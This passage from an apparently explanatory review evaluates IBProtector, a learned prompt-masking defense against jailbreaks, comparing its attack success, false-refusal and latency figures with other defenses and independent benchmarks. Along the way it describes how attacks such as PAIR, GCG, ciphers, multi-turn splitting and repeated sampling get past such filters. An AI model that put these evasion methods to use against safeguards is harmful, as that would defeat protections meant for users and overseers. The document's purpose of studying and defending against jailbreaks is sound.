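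Liu and colleagues tested one PAIR prompt per request. An attacker who can try several would probably succeed more often than the reported rates of 19.2% and 16.7%, with or without a defense.

### Harmless questions

IBProtector rarely made the target models refuse trivia questions. The table shows the BAR on the 230 test questions.

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 98.7% |
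| SmoothLLM, one copy | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| RA-LLM, one copy | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Semantic Smooth, one copy | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| Self Defense | 79.6% | 92.6% |
| IBProtector | 96.5% | 97.0% |

Compared with no defense, IBProtector left three more harmless questions unanswered on Vicuna and four more on Llama 2. Self Defense, which uses a second instance of the model to check whether the first one's reply is harmful, left far more unanswered.

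The BAR uses the same phrase list as the ASR, so it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. If masking removed the key word from a question and the model confidently gave a wrong answer, the question would still count as answered. TriviaQA comes with correct answers, so Liu and colleagues could have checked accuracy, but they report only the BAR. Short trivia questions are also fairly easy to answer with a few words missing. Masking might do more harm to a request to fix a program or check a contract.

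Another problem is that Liu and colleagues measured ASR and BAR on slightly different systems. For the BAR tests, they removed the models' default system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) because these made the models refuse more harmless questions. They did this for every defense, so the comparison is fair, but anyone who keeps the default prompts should expect more refusals than the table shows.

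Liu and colleagues also tested whether rude words in harmless questions set off false alarms. They had GPT-4o write 100 such questions, such as "Why is procrastination such a pain in the ass?" Most of the filters, including IBProtector, had little effect on whether the model answered, which rules out a crude sensitivity to swearing. A harder test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

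In *SoK*, a more recent review of jailbreak defenses, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms on a larger sample of 1,805 normal prompts from two benchmarks. They argue that a defense needs testing on three things together: how many attacks it stops, how often it blocks harmless prompts, and how much delay and memory use it adds.

### Training and running cost

IBProtector adds little delay. Averaged over both attacks and both models, a reply took 4.89 seconds with IBProtector and 4.59 seconds without a defense, an increase of about 6.5%. One copy of SmoothLLM took 4.73 seconds, and one copy of RA-LLM took 4.95 seconds. Self Defense took 8.99 seconds and Semantic Smooth took 9.28 seconds, about twice as long as a reply without a defense.

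The difference comes mostly from how language models generate text. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, but it generates its reply one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. IBProtector's extractor computes all the keep-probabilities in one pass over the prompt, without generating any text, and its network has 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 13 billion for the target models. Semantic Smooth has to generate a new prompt before the target model can start its answer, and Self Defense can check an answer only once it is complete.

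The full stops don't save any time, because the masked prompt is as long as the original.

The total computation for SmoothLLM and Semantic Smooth grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies, although an operator with enough hardware could run the copies in parallel. Liu and colleagues' formula for computation treats RA-LLM the same way, counting a full reply to every copy. This overstates RA-LLM's computation, since it needs only the start of each reply.

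These timings come from attack prompts, not ordinary questions. The extractor would take a larger share of the time when the answer is shorter. Liu and colleagues also capped the extractor at 400 tokens, so the results don't cover long documents or conversations. They don't report memory use, but at the usual two bytes per parameter, TinyLlama needs about 2.2 gigabytes, compared with 26 for Vicuna-13B.

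Training takes 15 to 25 minutes on a cluster with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor and four older V100s, not counting the time needed to produce the attack prompts. At GCG's default of about 256,000 queries per suffix, optimizing 400 prompts separately would take roughly 100 million queries to the target model. Reusing existing attack prompts would avoid most of this computation, but an operator who wanted fresh GCG attacks on a new model would probably use far more computation to generate them than to train the extractor.

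## Unseen attacks, other models and attackers who adapt

The main tests used the same two attacks and the same target model as the extractor's training. Real attackers can use other methods, and an operator may want to protect a model that wasn't used in that training. Liu and colleagues ran smaller tests of both situations, and of an attacker who can watch the defended model's replies and try again.

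### Attacks absent from training

Three of the new attacks produce mostly readable prompts. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, GPTFuzz mutates existing jailbreak templates, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it inside another scenario. Liu and colleagues took 185 such prompts for Vicuna and 138 for Llama 2 from EasyJailbreak, a public collection. The table lists the ASR and the average harm score GPT-4 assigned, on a scale of 1 to 5. "Unlearning" is a form of fine-tuning meant to make the model forget harmful responses.

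| Defense | Vicuna, ASR | Vicuna, harm | Llama 2, ASR | Llama 2, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 4.225 | 29.0% | 1.883 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.8% | 1.772 | 5.1% | 1.192 |
| Unlearning | 28.3% | 1.815 | 5.1% | 1.233 |
| Self Defense | 28.7% | 1.725 | 8.7% | 1.792 |
| SmoothLLM | 81.1% | 2.168 | 35.5% | 1.992 |
| RA-LLM | 54.1% | 1.892 | 2.2% | 1.253 |
| Semantic Smooth | 49.2% | 2.022 | 5.1% | 1.101 |
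| IBProtector | 18.9% | 1.854 | 0.7% | 1.036 |

IBProtector has the lowest ASR on both models. On Vicuna, its ASR is almost the same as it was against PAIR (19.2%), so the extractor seems to have learned more than patterns specific to the two attacks in its training set. On Llama 2 it has only a small lead over RA-LLM, letting through one prompt to RA-LLM's three.

IBProtector compares less favorably on harm scores for Vicuna, where fine-tuning, unlearning and Self Defense all do better. Its average score is also higher than its 35 counted failures can explain. Even if all 35 had received the worst score of 5, the average would be only 1.76, so GPT-4 must have found harm in some replies that were counted as refusals using the refusal list.

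Another problem with the comparison to fine-tuning and unlearning is that Liu and colleagues may have tested these two defenses on a different set of prompts. No whole number of prompts out of 185 gives 26.8% or 28.3%, but 37 out of 138 is 26.8% and 39 out of 138 is 28.3%.

### An independent test

Liu and colleagues pooled the results for the three attacks, which hides any differences between them. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports each attack separately. Its benchmark, built mainly at China Telecom's AI institute, has 342 harmful requests. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used it to test 29 defenses against 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B, a smaller version of the Vicuna model that Liu and colleagues used. The table shows the ASR for seven of the attacks and the average over all 19.

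| Attack | None | IBProtector | SmoothLLM | RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 74% | 14% | 37% | 3% |
| GCG | 58% | 42% | 8% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 50% | 17% | 36% | 15% |
| GPTFuzz | 72% | 27% | 17% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM | 47% | 39% | 35% | 13% |
| Past tense | 54% | 45% | 46% | 35% |
| Morpheus | 77% | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Average of 19 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 13% |

IBProtector again did well against PAIR and clearly reduced the success of AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. It did little against ReNeLLM or the past-tense attack, which turns a request into a question about how people used to do something. Few defenses helped much against that attack, perhaps because it adds no surrounding text that a filter could remove. Morpheus, an attacking agent that adjusts its approach over several rounds, still succeeded almost half the time.

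The most surprising result is for GCG, where Liu and colleagues reported an ASR of 1.7% on Vicuna-13B but Chen and colleagues found 42% on Vicuna-7B, and only one of the other 28 defenses did worse. Some of this gap could come from scoring. Chen and colleagues tried 19 scoring methods, and GCG's success rate against the undefended model ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the method. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six common scoring methods on replies labeled by people, also warns that apparent progress from one study to the next can depend heavily on the scoring method.

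But scoring doesn't easily explain why SmoothLLM and RA-LLM did so much better than IBProtector in the same test. The training prompts might. Liu and colleagues trained the extractor on 400 GCG prompts made for the model it would protect, and an extractor trained on other prompts might miss these suffixes. If so, an operator would need to make new GCG prompts for each new model, which is the computationally demanding part of the training.

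On average, IBProtector halved the ASR and ranked near the middle of the 29 defenses. RA-LLM ranked first, which fits the earlier suspicion that Liu and colleagues' one-copy test understated its effectiveness. The ASR doesn't measure how often a defense wrongly refuses harmless prompts.

### Other target models

To test transfer between models, Liu and colleagues trained an extractor with Vicuna-13B as the target and then placed it in front of six other models:

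- Vicuna-7B
- Llama 2
- ChatGLM3-6B
- Mistral-7B
- GPT-3.5
- GPT-4

The attacks on these models used PAIR prompts from EasyJailbreak. IBProtector's learned masks lowered the attack success rate even on models that were not used to train the extractor, while SmoothLLM's random changes did not, even with several copies of each prompt. This comparison is fairer to SmoothLLM than the main one, which gave it only one copy.

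Liu and colleagues conclude that the extractor keeps harmful content that other models can recognize too. That is plausible, but some of the target models are closely related. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B are both versions of Llama 2, fine-tuned in the same way. The closed models are less similar, but their results are weaker evidence of protection because few of the attacks worked on them even without a defense.

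Transfer also has a technical drawback. The extractor selects from its own tokens, and another model may split the masked text differently, so a word fragment surrounded by full stops could become a sequence that was rare in the new model's training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that an extractor trained for the target model is best. For closed models, that would require the reinforcement-learning version, which they did not test.

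### Ciphers

Some jailbreaks hide a request in a code that the model can read. For example, a Caesar cipher shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, so a shift of three turns "bread" into "euhdg". Liu and colleagues tried four such attacks on GPT-4, using 50 requests from AdvBench.

IBProtector reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the Caesar cipher from 56% to 24%, while the next best defense, Semantic Smooth, reduced it to 38%. For Morse code, IBProtector and RA-LLM both reduced the ASR from 30% to 18%. The attack that writes letters as ASCII codes never succeeded against undefended GPT-4. SelfCipher resembles a jailbreak by example more than a real code, and IBProtector reduced its ASR from 52% to 26%.

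Liu and colleagues applied every defense before encoding the request, so that defenses that depend on meaning would have readable text to work with. But in a real attack, the attacker encodes the request before sending it, so the defender never sees the plain version. The test shows that GPT-4 complies less often when someone removes words from a request before encoding it, but not that IBProtector can defend against ciphers.

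A real extractor would have to score strings like "euhdg", which are unlike anything in its training set. It might still stop the attack by accident, since replacing parts of a coded message can make it unreadable. Chen and colleagues found that IBProtector reduced the success rate of cipher attacks on Vicuna-7B from 17% to 5%, but a weak model often fails to follow a cipher even without a defense.

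### When the attacker can try again

All the tests above used prewritten attack prompts. PAIR can also run against the defended system, where the attacking model revises its prompts based on the replies to their masked versions. Liu and colleagues tested this on 50 requests, allowing up to 20 rounds with three new prompts in each. The table shows how often PAIR succeeded and the average number of rounds.

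| Defense | Vicuna, ASR | Vicuna, rounds | Llama 2, ASR | Llama 2, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 6.1 | 52% | 13.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 96% | 5.9 | 52% | 14.1 |
| RA-LLM | 90% | 6.4 | 58% | 13.3 |
| Semantic Smooth | 86% | 8.4 | 44% | 14.3 |
| IBProtector | 52% | 15.6 | 36% | 16.2 |

IBProtector was the only defense to make a large difference on Vicuna, where it stopped 20 requests that would otherwise have succeeded. On Llama 2, it stopped eight, which could be partly chance with only 50 requests.

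The average number of rounds is harder to interpret because it may count each failed attack as 20 rounds. If it does, successful attacks on Vicuna took about 11.5 rounds with IBProtector and 4.8 without it. On Llama 2 the figures would be 9.4 and 8.0, a much smaller increase.

When PAIR attacked Vicuna with IBProtector in place, it succeeded on 26 of 50 requests (52%). When Liu and colleagues generated PAIR prompts against the undefended model and masked them afterward, only 19.2% worked. The two tests used different numbers of requests and possibly different settings, but the gap suggests that feedback from the defended model helps the attacker a great deal. PAIR was also limited to 60 prompts per request, which is few for an automated attack. Research in 2025 found that defenses that do well against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

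PAIR also adapts only in a limited way, because it sees the replies but has no information about the extractor. Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes against the extractor itself. With access to both models, such an attacker could search for text that makes the target comply after masking, using the same kind of gradients that train the extractor. The attacker could look for suffixes that survive the mask. Because earlier text affects the scores of later tokens, the attacker could also write an introduction that makes the extractor drop the words most likely to trigger a refusal.

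Keeping the extractor's weights secret would make it harder for attackers to adapt, but Liu and colleagues released their code, so an attacker could train a similar extractor and hope that an attack on it also works against the original.

More simply, an attacker could send the same prompt repeatedly. The published algorithm samples a new mask each time, and one of these masks may leave the attack working. If a prompt gets through on 5% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20. An operator could prevent this by fixing the mask for each prompt, but the attacker could then change the prompt slightly to get a different mask.

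### Fluent attacks on newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2023. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six other input-side defenses on newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub. The prompts are fluent role-plays, personas and hypothetical scenarios. In one, plane-crash survivors need instructions for making guns and drugs, and there is a character for each kind of expertise.

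Without any defense, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, so the average ASR across the six models was 13.3%. The defenses barely changed this average, which was 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 16.0% with Semantic Smooth and 10.7% with Self-Denoised Smoothing. Self-Denoised Smoothing masks 30% of the tokens at random, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies.

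Pratap and colleagues argue that these attacks have no separate part to remove, because the harmful content is the meaning of the prompt, so the attack remains after any rewriting that keeps that meaning. They also emphasize that defenses can make attacks more successful, citing Phi-4, on which the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM.

The averages are too close to rank the defenses. Gemma's ASR rose from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that look statistically unusual. A filter that only blocks or passes prompts should not make a model less safe, so a 5-point difference probably reflects randomness in the replies or the scoring. Phi-4's ASR rose by 14 points, but that is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for making so many.

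Pratap and colleagues did not test IBProtector. The closest method in their audit is Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks words at random and has a model fill them in. Its results varied by model. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4, though the rise was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that a model asked to complete a masked role-play will often restore the role-play. IBProtector avoids this problem because it leaves the gaps in place. It also learns which words to mask, and its results on PAIR and AutoDAN show that learned masks can work against fluent prompts. The failure of random masking and rewriting therefore doesn't imply that IBProtector would fail.

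Two other findings probably do apply to IBProtector. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defense for these single prompts. IBProtector relies on the target model to refuse, so it adds little when a model already refuses everything and may not protect one that complies with plainly stated harmful requests.

Pratap and colleagues also split harmful goals across four turns, each of which looked innocent. These attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average, even with a conversation monitor in place. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, failed in 75.7% of conversations. A mask that highlights the harmful words in a prompt can't help much if no single prompt contains them.

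Length could also be a problem. The prompts in the single-turn test averaged about 400 tokens, the most that Liu and colleagues' extractor processes, so many of them would exceed its limit.

### Extracting the request without losing the prompt

Two defenses from 2025 also try to separate a request from the text around it, but they keep the original prompt available to the target model. Neither team compared its method with IBProtector.

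In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) train a small model to pick out the words that express the user's intention. The target model receives the full prompt along with a system message that states this intention. In one example, the prompt sets up a role in a detective novel, and the system message states that the user is asking for a plan to sell illegal goods online. Stating the request without the fiction is meant to help the target model recognize that it is harmful. If the small model makes a mistake on a harmless question, the target model can still read the original.

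Unlike IBProtector, SecurityLingua doesn't need the target model's gradients for training. Li and colleagues used other language models to make 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts, then marked each word in the long version to keep or discard. The resulting compressor can work with any target model, including closed ones. GPT-4o refused to process 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so Li and colleagues used less restricted models for those.

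Across four attacks on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average attack success rate was 35% without a defense, 7% with SmoothLLM and 1% with SecurityLingua. Most of the improvement came from one attack, which uses random search to optimize a prompt and succeeded 78% to 93% of the time on undefended models. SecurityLingua reduced that to between 3% and 5%. It added about 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt.

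Li and colleagues also measured whether answers stayed correct, which Liu and colleagues did not. GPT-4's average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning was 69.7 without a defense, 72.0 with SecurityLingua and 58.0 with SmoothLLM. One drawback of keeping the prompt intact is that all of the attacker's text still reaches the target model. An attacker could try to mislead the compressor or tell the target model to ignore the system message.

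*CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to reduce a prompt to a one-line core question. The target model then separately answers the core question alone and the full prompt with the core question placed before and after it. The system refuses if either answer is a refusal or a separate check finds harmful content in either one. On Vicuna-7B, the paper's results table gives an ASR of 6% for GCG and 2% for PAIR, but its text gives 2% and 4%. Without a defense, the table gives 100% and 88%. Answer quality on ordinary instructions stayed about the same, but the system has to generate the core question and two answers for each prompt.

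In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the attacker asks for a hacking tutorial as part of a video game, and the extracted core still includes the words "in a fictional video game scenario". The target model answered both versions, and the system refused only because its last check found harmful content in one of the answers. IBProtector has no such check, so if the target model answers a masked prompt, the user receives the answer.
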